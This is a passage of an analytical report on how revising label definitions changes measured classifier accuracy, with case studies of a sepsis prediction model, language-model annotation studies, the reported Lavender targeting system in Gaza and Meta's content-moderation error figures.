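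The rankings differ because precision, unlike AUROC, depends on how common sepsis is under each definition. At a threshold of 9, the model flagged 21.2% of encounters, or about 42,000, and 11.4% of those flags were correct under Sepsis-3. Only 2,366 encounters met SEP-1, so even if the model had flagged all of them, its precision would have been about 5.6%. A model that scored patients at random would have an area under the precision-recall curve equal to the share of encounters with sepsis. Dividing each definition's area by that share removes much of the effect of prevalence and puts the definitions in the same order as AUROC does.

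Dutta and colleagues say the model performed best on Sepsis-3, which is true of precision but not of AUROC. A hospital could use the same scores to argue either that the model works best on the definition it was trained on or that it works better on another.

The definitions also put the onset of sepsis at different times. The median time from arrival to onset was 4.1 hours under Sepsis-3, 5.8 under SEP-1 and 1.7 under the Adult Sepsis Event. The researchers used the model's highest score before onset for patients with sepsis, and its highest score from the whole stay for everyone else. An early onset therefore leaves less time for the model to give a high score to a patient with sepsis, which may partly explain the low AUROC for the Adult Sepsis Event.

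The overall figures also overstate the model's performance, because 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, AUROC was 0.75 under Sepsis-3, 0.84 under SEP-1 and 0.69 under the Adult Sepsis Event. The gap between the highest and lowest AUROC is 15 points for these patients, compared with 9 for all encounters.

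For comparison, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the same version of the model in four US health systems and reported AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. AUROC therefore varied about as much between definitions within one hospital group as it did between health systems.

### Definitions that overlap without nesting

Moving from SEP-1 to the Adult Sepsis Event, or from there to Sepsis-3, removes some cases as well as adding others. Among patients whom emergency departments sent home, 44 met SEP-1 but only six met the Adult Sepsis Event. So at least 38 met SEP-1 but not the Adult Sepsis Event, even though the Adult Sepsis Event has more cases overall. Its requirement for four days of antibiotics probably excluded most of them.

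The Adult Sepsis Event also measures organ failure differently from Sepsis-3, using a simplified version of SOFA. In a study described by MDedge, the simplified score identified 60% of the patients who met the Sepsis-3 criteria, and 18% of the patients it identified did not meet them. Switching between any two of these definitions can therefore add some cases and drop others, so the guarantee that widening never lowers precision does not apply. Dutta and colleagues' main results give the total under each definition but not the overlap, so a reader cannot work out how often the model flagged patients who met only one of two definitions.

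Sepsis-3 may soon change too, because researchers have updated the SOFA score it uses. *Impact of the updated SOFA-2 score on sepsis diagnosis and prognosis* applied both versions to 74,615 patients with suspected infections. The new version added 6.8% of them to the sepsis group and removed 3.5%, for a comparability ratio of 1.07. In *A Comparative Evaluation of SIRS, NEWS2, SOFA, and the Novel SOFA-2 Score*, the old version identified 269 patients and the new one identified 249, all among those 269, for a ratio of 0.93. Because the revision raised the count in one set of patients and lowered it in another, a hospital that adopts the new score would need to code its own records under both versions instead of using a published ratio.

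### Three readings of one definition

Hospitals and researchers can also interpret the same definition differently. Sepsis-3 does not specify exactly when sepsis begins, but a model that predicts sepsis has to be built around an onset time. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, tested three interpretations of onset found in the literature: when organs begin to fail, when doctors first suspect an infection, and whichever comes first.

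They used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital, and trained three kinds of model to predict sepsis six hours ahead. The first figure in each cell is the AUROC from the main experiment, and the figure in brackets comes from a later check:

| Reading of onset | Boosted decision trees | Neural network | Survival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ failure | 0.832 (0.832) | 0.805 (0.796) | 0.799 (0.785) |
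| Suspected infection | 0.869 (0.851) | 0.856 (0.805) | 0.844 (0.795) |
| Whichever is earlier | 0.829 (0.829) | 0.793 (0.793) | 0.780 (0.780) |

In the main experiment, the choice of reading changed AUROC by 0 to 6 points, and the choice of model changed it by 1 to 5. The decision trees had the highest AUROC under every reading. But someone who compared the trees' 0.829 under the "earlier" reading with the survival model's 0.844 under "suspected infection" would conclude that the survival model was better.

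Much of the gap between readings arose because each one excluded different patients. Cohen and colleagues left out anyone who developed sepsis within four hours of entering intensive care. The "earlier" reading puts onset soonest, so it excluded the most patients, and the remaining patients were harder to predict. To test this effect, they applied its exclusions to all three readings. The difference between the best and worst readings fell from 6 points to between 1 and 2 for the neural network and the survival model, and from 4 points to 2 for the decision trees. With the same exclusions, the choice of model mattered more than the reading of onset, which reverses the paper's headline result.

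Readers comparing published studies would still see the original gap, because researchers choose their exclusions along with their definitions. Moor, Rieck and colleagues (2021), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning*, reviewed 22 studies. Twelve based their labels on the older Sepsis-2 definition, nine on Sepsis-3, and one on doctors' judgements. Two studies that applied Sepsis-3 to MIMIC-III found 1,840 and 570 cases. Their entry criteria differed, but Moor and colleagues could not fully trace such discrepancies because 19 of the 21 studies with computer-generated labels had not released their labelling code.

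*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments*, a later meta-analysis, treats the definitions as different prediction targets. It found higher AUROCs in studies that took their labels from diagnosis codes, and argues that models score lower under Sepsis-3 because the task is harder, not because the models are worse. Diagnosis codes also have a problem, because payment may affect how readily hospitals assign them.

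Cohen and colleagues retrained every model for each interpretation of onset, so they compared nine classifiers rather than rescoring one. Their results show how hard the task is under each interpretation, but not how the published accuracy of a system already in use would change if a hospital changed its interpretation.

### Language models given rival definitions

Relabelling thousands of records by hand is expensive, so researchers increasingly use a language model, with the definition included in its instructions. The accuracy of the labels is then limited by how well the model applies the definition. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the definition changes the labels.

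The researchers collected 25 published definitions of six concepts: protest, assassination, terrorism, hate speech, climate contrarianism and fake news. Three models (Google's Gemma 4 31B, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5) labelled the same texts under each definition of a concept, choosing "include", "exclude" or "indeterminate". Rewording an instruction can be enough to change a model's answers, so the researchers also paraphrased some definitions without altering their rules. They then compared how many labels changed when the definition changed with how many changed when only the wording did.

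For every concept and every model, switching to a new definition changed more labels on average than paraphrasing the existing one. For protest, a new definition changed 40% to 47% of labels, depending on the model, while paraphrasing changed 6% to 12%. For hate speech, a new definition changed 3% to 5% and paraphrasing changed 1% to 2%, in a random sample where the models found little hate speech under any definition.

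The share of texts labeled positive depended heavily on the definition. Of 3,249 texts about possible protests, Gemma labeled 9.1% positive under the narrowest definition and 68.6% under the broadest. The range was 5.5% to 66.1% for Qwen and 8.8% to 72.0% for Sonnet. One text described about a dozen people outside a high school who wanted a school board member to resign. All three models labeled it positive under a definition that required three participants and negative under one that required 50. Many news reports do not give the size of the crowd, which is one reason the models could not classify up to 63% of the texts under some definitions. Mamaev and colleagues deliberately included borderline cases, so the share of positives would probably vary less in a typical collection.

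One comparison used a real revision to the rules of the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States. The 2024 edition stopped counting labour strikes, which the 2021 edition had included. The share of texts included fell from 68.6% to 61.3% with Gemma and from 66.1% to 57.6% with Qwen, but only from 72.0% to 70.3% with Sonnet. Sonnet's net change was small even though it gave a fifth of the texts a different label. It moved 309 texts from "include" to "exclude" and 14 the other way, but the number included fell by only about 55, so a net total of roughly 240 must have moved from "indeterminate" to "include".

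The researchers also tested the Global Terrorism Database's definition of assassination, which counts attempts, against a stricter version they wrote that counts only successful assassinations. Any text that meets the stricter version must also meet the original. Yet of the texts that the models included under the stricter version, they included only 90.4% to 95.5% under the original. Paraphrasing alone changed 12% to 15% of the labels for assassination, so ordinary inconsistency could account for these failures. They would still matter to an evaluator who used a model to produce reference labels, because a change that only widened the definition would appear to drop some cases, and measured precision could fall when, according to the formula, it cannot.

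Mamaev and colleagues had no correct labels for most of their texts, so they could show that labels changed but not whether they became more accurate. *To Jev or Not?* (2026), a study of models for moderating hate speech, compared the models' answers with existing human labels. Giving a model a written version of a dataset's own definition changed between 2.8% and 28% of its answers. But of 28 comparisons, agreement with the human labels improved significantly in eight and worsened significantly in another eight. On one dataset, the definition changed 21% of one model's answers, bringing 7% of all its answers into agreement with the human labels and taking 14% out of agreement. The models may have misapplied the definition, or the people who labelled the texts may not have followed it closely.

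Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, found that models followed definitions much less closely. They shuffled the definitions in a set of coding rules, so that the label "rally", for example, might carry the definition of a march. On reports of US protests, the small model Mistral-7B followed the shuffled definitions 11% of the time and the original meanings 56% of the time. The researchers then trained two small models further on human labels made under the original rules. Agreement with the original meanings rose by 5 to 29 percentage points in all six combinations of model and dataset, but agreement with the shuffled definitions rose reliably in only one.

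The two studies can be reconciled, partly because they changed the label definitions in different ways. Shuffling requires a model to use familiar words in the wrong sense, whereas a rival definition of protest usually changes only which borderline events count. Mishra and colleagues also used smaller, older models for this test. Their result is most relevant to an institution that has trained a labelling model on its old labels and then revises the written definition. Before relying on the new labels, the institution should check that the model has not reproduced the old ones.

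### Repairing a classifier after a known revision

Some definitions are exact enough for a computer to apply without a language model. Lamaakal used such definitions to build a test, RuleShift-Bench, from four large datasets covering mobile payments, census records, network traffic and scientific papers. For each dataset, he wrote a rule that assigned the labels, then revised it in predefined ways. One revision lowered a threshold from the 75th percentile to the 60th, which raised the share of records above it from 25% to 40%. Others added a condition, removed one, exchanged "and" for "or", or changed a rule about how records relate to each other.

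His repair method starts by comparing the old and new rules. It then uses a stored history of which conditions decided each label to set aside records that the revision cannot have affected. It relabels the others where necessary and updates the classifier on the changed records, together with a sample of unchanged ones so that it does not forget them. Averaged over the datasets and these five kinds of revision, the results were:

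| | Accuracy under the new rule | Past records reprocessed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier, left alone | 82.7% | none | none |
| Relabel everything and retrain | 92.8% | 100% | 993 seconds |
| Lamaakal's repair | 92.3% | 14.7% | 179 seconds |
| Repair with the affected records known in advance | 92.6% | 10.8% | 154 seconds |

The old classifier scored 10.1 points below the fully retrained one, a gap close to the share of past records in the disagreement set (10.8%). A gap of about this size is expected, because a classifier that has learned the old rule well will be wrong about most of the records whose labels the new rule changes.

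Repair recovered nearly all of this loss in about a fifth of the time. Lamaakal also reports that repair caught 94.6% of the affected records, but that figure is hard to interpret because reprocessing the same number of records at random scored 71.1% on the same measure. A random 14.7% of the collection should contain only about 14.7% of the affected records.

The savings depend on the stored history. Without it, the method had to reprocess every record and took 862 seconds. The savings would also shrink if a revision changed most labels, or if people had to judge each case because a computer couldn't apply the rule. The accuracy figures above exclude the benchmark's hardest revision, in which the rule and the population change together.

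RuleShift-Bench also revises its rules regardless of what the classifier already gets right, so it doesn't test the case where an institution revises a rule so that the classifier's errors count as correct.

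## A reported military case, Lavender and the meaning of "operative"

In April 2024, journalists reported that the Israeli military was using a machine-learning system called Lavender to help choose people to bomb in Gaza, and that its own staff had found the system 90% accurate. They also reported that the definition of "operative" changed while the system was in use. The military denies having a system of this kind. It has published no scores, labels or grading rules, so outsiders cannot rescore Lavender as researchers rescored the sepsis model, but the reports contain enough detail to narrow down what the 90% could mean.

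### What the officers said

Six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. He reported their accounts in *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. He also shared the accounts with the Guardian, which published *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024). Both articles rely on the same six people, so they do not corroborate each other.

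The officers said that Lavender learned from data on known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. It then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and people who scored above a threshold became potential targets. Abraham writes that in earlier wars the army had bombed only senior commanders in their homes. After 7 October it decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever their rank, and the list grew from dozens of people to tens of thousands.

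About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They concluded it was 90% accurate, and the army then allowed officers to act on its selections without examining the intelligence behind them. The sources said the only remaining check on a supposed junior militant's identity was whether the target was a man. One senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said this check took him about 20 seconds.

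A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included civil defence workers and other employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. He argued that this would make the system flag other civilians too, because it had learned to associate a civilian pattern of communication with Hamas.

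B. said the list peaked at 37,000 people but changed constantly, because the number "depends on where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". He said the army at times defined the term more broadly, and the system began to return police officers and civil defence staff, who "don't really endanger soldiers".

B. also described superiors shouting for more targets. On days when too few people had a high enough rating, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Another officer said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an account from the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth of similar pressure in the cabinet. Two days into the war, the chief of staff said that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu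 asked, "Why not 5,000 targets?" If these accounts are accurate, officers had a strong reason to produce longer lists. B. links the pressure to the lower threshold, but no officer is reported as saying that the pressure caused the broader definition.

### The military's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian that it has no AI system for identifying terrorist operatives or predicting who might be one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources to produce up-to-date information on members of terrorist organisations, and said the database "is not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack." According to the IDF, analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and any further restrictions in IDF directives.

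The IDF also said in its reply that a lawful target under international law is a member of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or a person who takes a direct part in hostilities. It said that its legal policy on this had not changed during the war.

The IDF said it attacks only military targets and operatives, weighs the expected military advantage of each strike against the expected harm to civilians, and does not strike when that harm would be excessive. It accused Hamas of using civilians as human shields and fighting from homes, hospitals, mosques, schools and UN facilities. It said it investigates exceptional incidents, that most of its munitions are precision-guided, and that its pilots can also drop unguided bombs precisely. It rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. According to IBTimes UK's *Israeli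 AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, the IDF also called some of the claims put to it "baseless".

*The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024; last updated October 2026), a longer statement, takes the same position and gives no accuracy figure. It says that officers may not identify someone as a target solely because he appears in Lavender, and that an authorised intelligence officer must approve each target an analyst proposes.

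The denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture by the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that he described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the unit first used in Gaza in 2021 and which rates people by their likely association with a militant group. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The denial and the lecture could both be literally true if the IDF had stopped using that tool or used a different one to produce the ratings, but it has not said so.

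### How analysts have read the reports

Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, argues that the two accounts are compatible because the military describes how staff were supposed to use the tools and the officers describe what staff did. He also reports a defence from two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan. They say the tools contribute only to a very preliminary stage, after which legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers review the recommendations and sometimes send them back.

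Elliott doubts that such reviews could have been thorough, because the air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. That is fair evidence of haste, but it predates the army's general approval of Lavender, which reportedly came at the two-week mark. In a comment on the article, Cox, a former military lawyer, objected to its reliance on unnamed sources and argued that the IDF may have used technology to comply with the law and reduce harm to civilians.

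Noah Sylvia of the British defence think tank RUSI writes in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems, but that the large number of targets struck suggests people were not analysing each one thoroughly.

*'NAZA'* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) describes a documentary based on interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Abraham and Szor had published some of the testimony in earlier reports, so the film is only partly new evidence. In *"Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system"* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis concluding that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. No second measurement of Lavender's accuracy appears to have been published.

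### What the 90% measured

If the officers' account is right, the 90% is a precision figure, because the checkers sampled only people the system had selected. It cannot be overall accuracy. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, and pre-war US and Israeli estimates reported by the Guardian put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 members. A system that flagged nobody would have been right about nearly 99% of the population.

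Sampling error is a minor concern. With 300 people in the sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 86% to 93%. The checkers' definition of a correct identification matters much more, and Abraham describes it in two ways. In one passage, the system had reached "90 percent accuracy in identifying an individual's affiliation with Hamas". In another, the remaining 10% were "not members of the Hamas military wing at all". Hamas also governed Gaza, so a police officer could be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing. If the system flagged him, checkers would count that as correct under the first description and as an error under the second.

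The same 90% is therefore compatible with very different samples. These are invented, with 300 people in each:

| What the checkers accepted | Fighters | Government staff | Neither | Reported accuracy | Share who were fighters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters only | 270 | 20 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| Anyone who worked for Hamas | 240 | 30 | 30 | 90% | 80% |
| Anyone who worked for Hamas | 150 | 120 | 30 | 90% | 50% |

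One of Abraham's sources doubted that the boundary was clear. He asked whether "operative" includes someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or someone who used to belong but has left. If the checkers had no written rule for such people, two of them could have graded the same sample differently.

It is also unclear whether the check came before or after the definition changed. The Guardian writes that Unit 8200 refined the algorithm and "tweaked its search parameters" in the first few weeks of the war, then mentions the sampling. Elliott takes the tweaks to have widened the search, which the Guardian does not say. If Elliott is right and the sample came later, the 90% may already include the wider group. If the widening came after the sample, the figure was out of date from then on. B. gives no dates for the periods of broader definition, and the officers disagree about the chronology. One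 said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, while another said the army began tracking everyone on the list a few weeks into the war, when ground troops entered Gaza.

The size of the list allows a rough check of the 90% figure. At 90% precision, a list of 37,000 would contain 33,300 militants, more than the estimated strength of Hamas's military wing. Even if Lavender had found all 25,000 to 30,000 of the wing's members, they would have made up only 68% to 81% of the list. To reach 33,300, the other 3,300 to 8,300 would have had to come from Islamic Jihad, again with nobody missed. The pre-war estimates may have been too low. If they were not, either precision had fallen below 90% by the time the list peaked, or the 90% counted as correct included people outside the armed groups.

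This makes it risky to apply the 10% error rate to the full list, as Emelie Andersin does in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* when she infers that the system may have misidentified thousands of civilians. Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700, but the number of people misidentified could be considerably higher if the list at its peak was less accurate than the early sample.

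The check could not show how many militants Lavender missed, because nobody is reported to have sampled people below the threshold. If there were 30,000 militants, a list of 1,000 people and a list of 30,000 could both be 90% precise, but the first would include 3% of the militants and the second 90%.

The figure also does not show who the strikes killed. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. Checking whether the named person belonged to Hamas would not show who was now carrying his phone. Another officer gave the example of a house with one operative and ten other people inside. Even if the system had identified every operative correctly, only one in eleven people in such houses would have been an operative.

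### A lower threshold or a wider definition

Accounts of Lavender often treat these two changes as one. Abraham reports B.'s explanation of how lowering the rating threshold produced more targets, then quotes him on "the bar of what a Hamas operative is." Andersin likewise writes that the "bar" was lowered and treats this as an expansion of the category.

Lowering the threshold flags more people without changing the definition of "operative", so any police officers it adds still count as errors. Widening the definition used for grading reclassifies some of those errors as correct, as the formulas for precision show, but does not change who is flagged. B. said the broader definition changed what the system returned. If so, someone must also have changed the system, by retraining it on different labels, altering its search parameters or lowering the threshold.

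The following invented figures assume 30,000 fighters. The first column is the starting point, and the other two show different ways of doubling the list:

| | Original system | Lower threshold | Retrained with government staff as "operatives" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 9,000 | 14,000 | 11,000 |
| Government staff flagged | 600 | 3,500 | 7,000 |
| Others flagged | 400 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
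| Total flagged | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Precision, fighters only | 90% | 70% | 55% |
| Precision, government staff included | 96% | 88% | 90% |
| Share of all fighters flagged | 30% | 47% | 37% |

Under the original definition, precision falls either way. But if the army retrained the system and graded it under the wider definition, the army could report 90% precision again, even though the share of fighters on the list had fallen from 90% to 55%.

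Lowering the threshold and training the system to treat police as operatives would both add police officers to the list, so an increase in their number would not show which change had occurred. Their ratings would help, because officers added only by a lower threshold would have ratings below the old threshold, while a system trained to treat police as operatives could rate them as highly as fighters.

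The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reports that Israeli "target officers" are apparently content to go with an 80% probability. This is consistent with the 90% figure if 80% was the minimum rating for an individual. If the ratings were accurate, everyone above that threshold would have at least an 80% chance of being a militant, and the average could well be 90%.

### Records that would settle the question

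The most useful record would contain the instructions given to the people who checked the sample, the date, the threshold in force and the grade for each person in the sample. If it also listed each person's role, an outsider could count the fighters, police officers and civil defence workers separately and recalculate precision under any definition of "operative". The record should also include how the checkers treated people whose role they could not establish.

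To work out when the changes happened, investigators would need a log of every threshold, set of training labels and search setting, with the number of people flagged each day. The Intelligence Directorate's procedure for identifying targets, which the IDF says it updates as needed, would show whether the written definition changed too. Technical documentation for Lavender would show whether it produced ratings at all. If Lavender was only a database, as the military says, the 90% figure must refer to another tool or to the quality of the database's entries.

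Later samples would show whether precision fell after the army began to rely on the system, and a sample of people below the threshold would help estimate how many militants it missed. Records made after strikes could have helped check precision, but according to Sylvia, the +972 report claims that the army stopped making damage assessments for junior militants.

The army appears to hold other records that separate militants from civilians. In 2025, +972 Magazine reported that, according to a classified army database, the vast majority of 6,000 Palestinians arrested in Gaza were civilians. Those detainees are not a sample of the people Lavender flagged, so their records can't be used to calculate Lavender's precision. But if the army has similar records for the people in its original sample, it could relabel those people by a single written standard.

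The same records would help to test the IDF's claim that its tools had "raised the accuracy of the human-led process", which it made to the Washington Post, according to The Jerusalem Post. To support that claim, the IDF would have to show how often analysts were right with and without the tools, using the same definition of a target for both.

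## Content moderation and AI safety classifiers whose rules are rewritten in use

Outsiders cannot see the rules or grades behind Lavender's 90%. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes its content rules, a log of edits to them, and estimates of its own mistakes. In January 2025 it narrowed its rules on hate speech, and within months it reported halving its mistakes in the United States. The published record isn't enough to determine fully how much of that drop came from the rule change, but it does rule out some explanations.

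### How a moderation label is made

A label on a social media post passes through several hands, and a policy edit affects each stage differently:

| Stage | What happens there | Effect of a policy edit |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | The company writes down what it bans | The text changes on a known date |
| Reviewer guidance | Staff add exceptions and examples, often unpublished | May change earlier, later or not at all |
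| Reviewer decisions | People label individual posts | Old labels on affected posts become wrong |
| Appeals | Reviewers look again at disputed decisions | A removal that was right when made may be reversed |
| Classifier | Engineers train software on past labels | The software keeps the old category until somebody retrains it or switches it off |

A platform can change its published rules without changing how reviewers label content. Before January 2025, Meta's published rules banned calls to exclude people from a space because of their gender, except in health and support groups. But according to *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025), a ruling by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, unpublished guidance already told reviewers to allow such calls about sport and let specialist teams allow them about bathrooms. The January edit published both exceptions, and ordinary reviewers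 now apply the bathroom exception too. For sport, the edit changed only the published rule, since reviewers had already been told to allow those calls.

Meta applies its current rules to all content on its platforms, regardless of when it was posted. The Oversight Board therefore judged two 2024 posts about transgender people under both the old and the new rules, which amounts to dual coding on a very small scale. All members agreed that neither post broke the new hate speech rules. A majority found that neither broke the old rules, but a minority found that both did. So the rule change altered the correct label for these posts only if the minority read the old rules correctly.

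Some labels also depend on facts outside the post, so a grader who sees only the post cannot determine the correct label. Meta's separate bullying policy prohibits misgendering a private adult, but only if the target reports it personally. The woman in one of the videos had not reported the post, and Meta said it would have broken the policy if she had.

Old labels can also stay in force after the rule behind them is dropped. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta promised to keep reviewing banned accounts, partly to make sure it was not enforcing "policies that no longer exist".

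### What Meta removed from the category

The edit log in Meta's *Hateful Conduct*, the current version of the rules, shows that Meta deleted bans on denying that a protected group exists, on saying "I hate" or "I don't like" such a group, and on calling its members vile or disgusting. Meta also began to allow allegations of mental illness based on gender or sexual orientation. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company would drop restrictions that were "out of touch with mainstream discourse", and Fortune (2025) reports that "recent elections" were cited as a catalyst.

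Treating deleted lines in Meta's hate speech policy as newly allowed content overstates how much the category shrank. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) lists deleted passages as content that Meta now allows, including comparisons of Black people to farm equipment and calls for "expelling certain groups". The current rules still ban the comparison, under a different heading, and still ban calls for general exclusion. Comparing the old and new texts also picks up rules that have only moved, so finding which posts changed label requires labeling the same posts under both versions (dual coding).

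### What Meta counted as a mistake

Throughout, Meta has defined a mistake as the removal of content that did not break its policies. What it has published about those mistakes has changed:

| Period | Published figure | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1 to 2 of every 10 removals may have been mistakes | Excludes action against large spam attacks |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 to end of first quarter of 2025 | Number of mistakes cut by half | United States |
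| Second quarter of 2025 | Mistakes down more than 75% "on a weekly basis" since the effort began | United States |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram | Worldwide |
| End of first half of 2026 | Precision about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram | Worldwide |

The first two rows come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the third from its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), and the last from its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

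These figures do not form a series, because the American ones show a fall in the number of mistakes, while the later worldwide ones give a rate. Precision above 90% and 87% means that less than 10% and 13% of removals, respectively, were wrong. Meta gave a range of 10% to 20% for December 2024. Both limits fall within that range, so the worldwide rate may have improved a lot or hardly at all.

To measure precision, Meta has reviewers relabel a sample of removed posts "according to our policies" (*Precision*, 2025). Two people may review an item, with a third to break ties. Meta does not say whether reviewers apply the policy in force when the post was removed or when they relabel it. The choice makes no difference for most posts, but it determines whether the removal counts as correct for a post that Meta took down on 6 January 2025 for denying that a group exists.

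### Fewer errors or a smaller category

If the flags stay the same, narrowing a category can't raise precision, because it can only turn correct flags into mistakes. On its own, the January edit would have turned some correct removals into mistakes, so the fall in mistakes that Meta reported must have come from a change in what it removed.

That change could still have followed from the edit. In this invented example, a platform removes 1,000 posts under its old rules and 150 of the removals are mistakes. New rules would permit 100 of the other 850 posts:

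| | Removals | Mistakes | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| New rules, same systems | 1,000 | 250 | 25% |
| New rules, and the platform switches off the classifier aimed at the permitted posts | 850 | 100 | 12% |
| Old rules, but the platform demands more confidence before removing anything | 600 | 75 | 12.5% |

In the third row, the discarded classifier had removed 150 posts, but the old rules required only 100 of those removals. Mistakes fall by a third, although every remaining classifier works as before. In the last row, mistakes fall by half with no change in the rules, but 325 posts that break the rules stay up.

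Meta's own explanation resembles the last row. The company says it turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes, gave other classifiers additional signals, raised thresholds, and sometimes required several layers of review. It does not list its narrower rules among the reasons. Meta had also decided to rely more on user reports for less severe violations. The digital rights group SMEX argues that mistakes fell largely because Meta was looking for fewer violations.

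According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, total removals fell by as much as 50%. If removals and mistakes both halve, precision stays the same. Removals did not fall by that much in every policy area, so precision probably improved somewhat, but the halved count of mistakes doesn't show by how much.

Hateful conduct is also too small a category to explain the whole fall in mistakes. EMARKETER puts removals for it at 3.4 million across Facebook and Instagram in the first quarter of 2025. Even if the figure had been twice as high before the edit, it would have been under 4% of all removals, since Meta was removing "millions" of items a day, or at least 180 million a quarter. These figures are worldwide, while the claimed halving of mistakes was in the United States, but the US mix of removals would have to be very different to change the conclusion.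 Most of the drop probably came from removing less content across many policies.

The split within hateful conduct is unknown because Meta has not published mistakes by policy area for the months before and after the edit. The overall precision figure is no substitute. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Meta counted 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Combined with the precision figures, those counts imply roughly 490 million removals or more. If hateful conduct removals stayed near 3.4 million, getting every one of them wrong would have lowered overall precision by less than a percentage point.

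Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes how the company reaches such counts. Meta measures precision separately for different kinds of violation, multiplies each figure by the number of removals, and adds up the results. So it has at least some of the figures by policy area that a reader would need. Meta says on the same page that the measure helps identify when changes to "automated systems or policies" lead to more or fewer mistakes, but it does not list policy changes among the reasons the count might change.

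### Prevalence and the people who label the samples

Meta also estimates prevalence, which it defines as the share of content views that go to violating content. It reported that prevalence stayed largely unchanged in early 2025 for most kinds of violation, and offered this as a sign that fewer removals had done little harm. This evidence is weaker for hateful conduct, because posts that the new rules permit no longer count as violations. Prevalence should therefore have dropped a little even if users saw the same posts. If it stayed flat, either few people had been seeing the newly permitted material, or views of material still banned had risen enough to offset the drop.

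The bullying figures allow a cleaner comparison because Meta did not revise its bullying policy in January. Prevalence on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributes to a spike in sharing in March.

In other quarters, the labelling changed even though the written rules did not. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes a measured rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook to better training for the people labelling samples. Changes in training and review also largely explained several increases in the third quarter of 2025. In the fourth quarter, measured nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, but Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says it only "appeared to increase" because labelling had changed.

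Meta published its first worldwide precision figures for the same quarter in which it changed reviewer training, and it has not said whether the change affected the figures. Reviewers who find more violations in a random sample may also find more among removed posts, which would raise precision.

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would use AI tools to help measure prevalence, starting with its next reports. In those reports, the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement, and this may well be right. But the measuring method was due to change between the two figures, so confirming the fall would require labelling the same sample by both methods.

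An outside audit might not resolve such doubts. Auditors who examined Meta's figures for late 2021 found them fairly stated against criteria that Meta had specified. In their opinion, included in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), they also warned that different acceptable techniques "can result in materially different measurements".

### Accuracy figures under the Digital Services Act

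Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation. The largest platforms must also break these indicators down by language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) supplies a common template with fields for accuracy, precision and recall. The largest platforms had to use it in their reports on the second half of 2025, which were due in early 2026.

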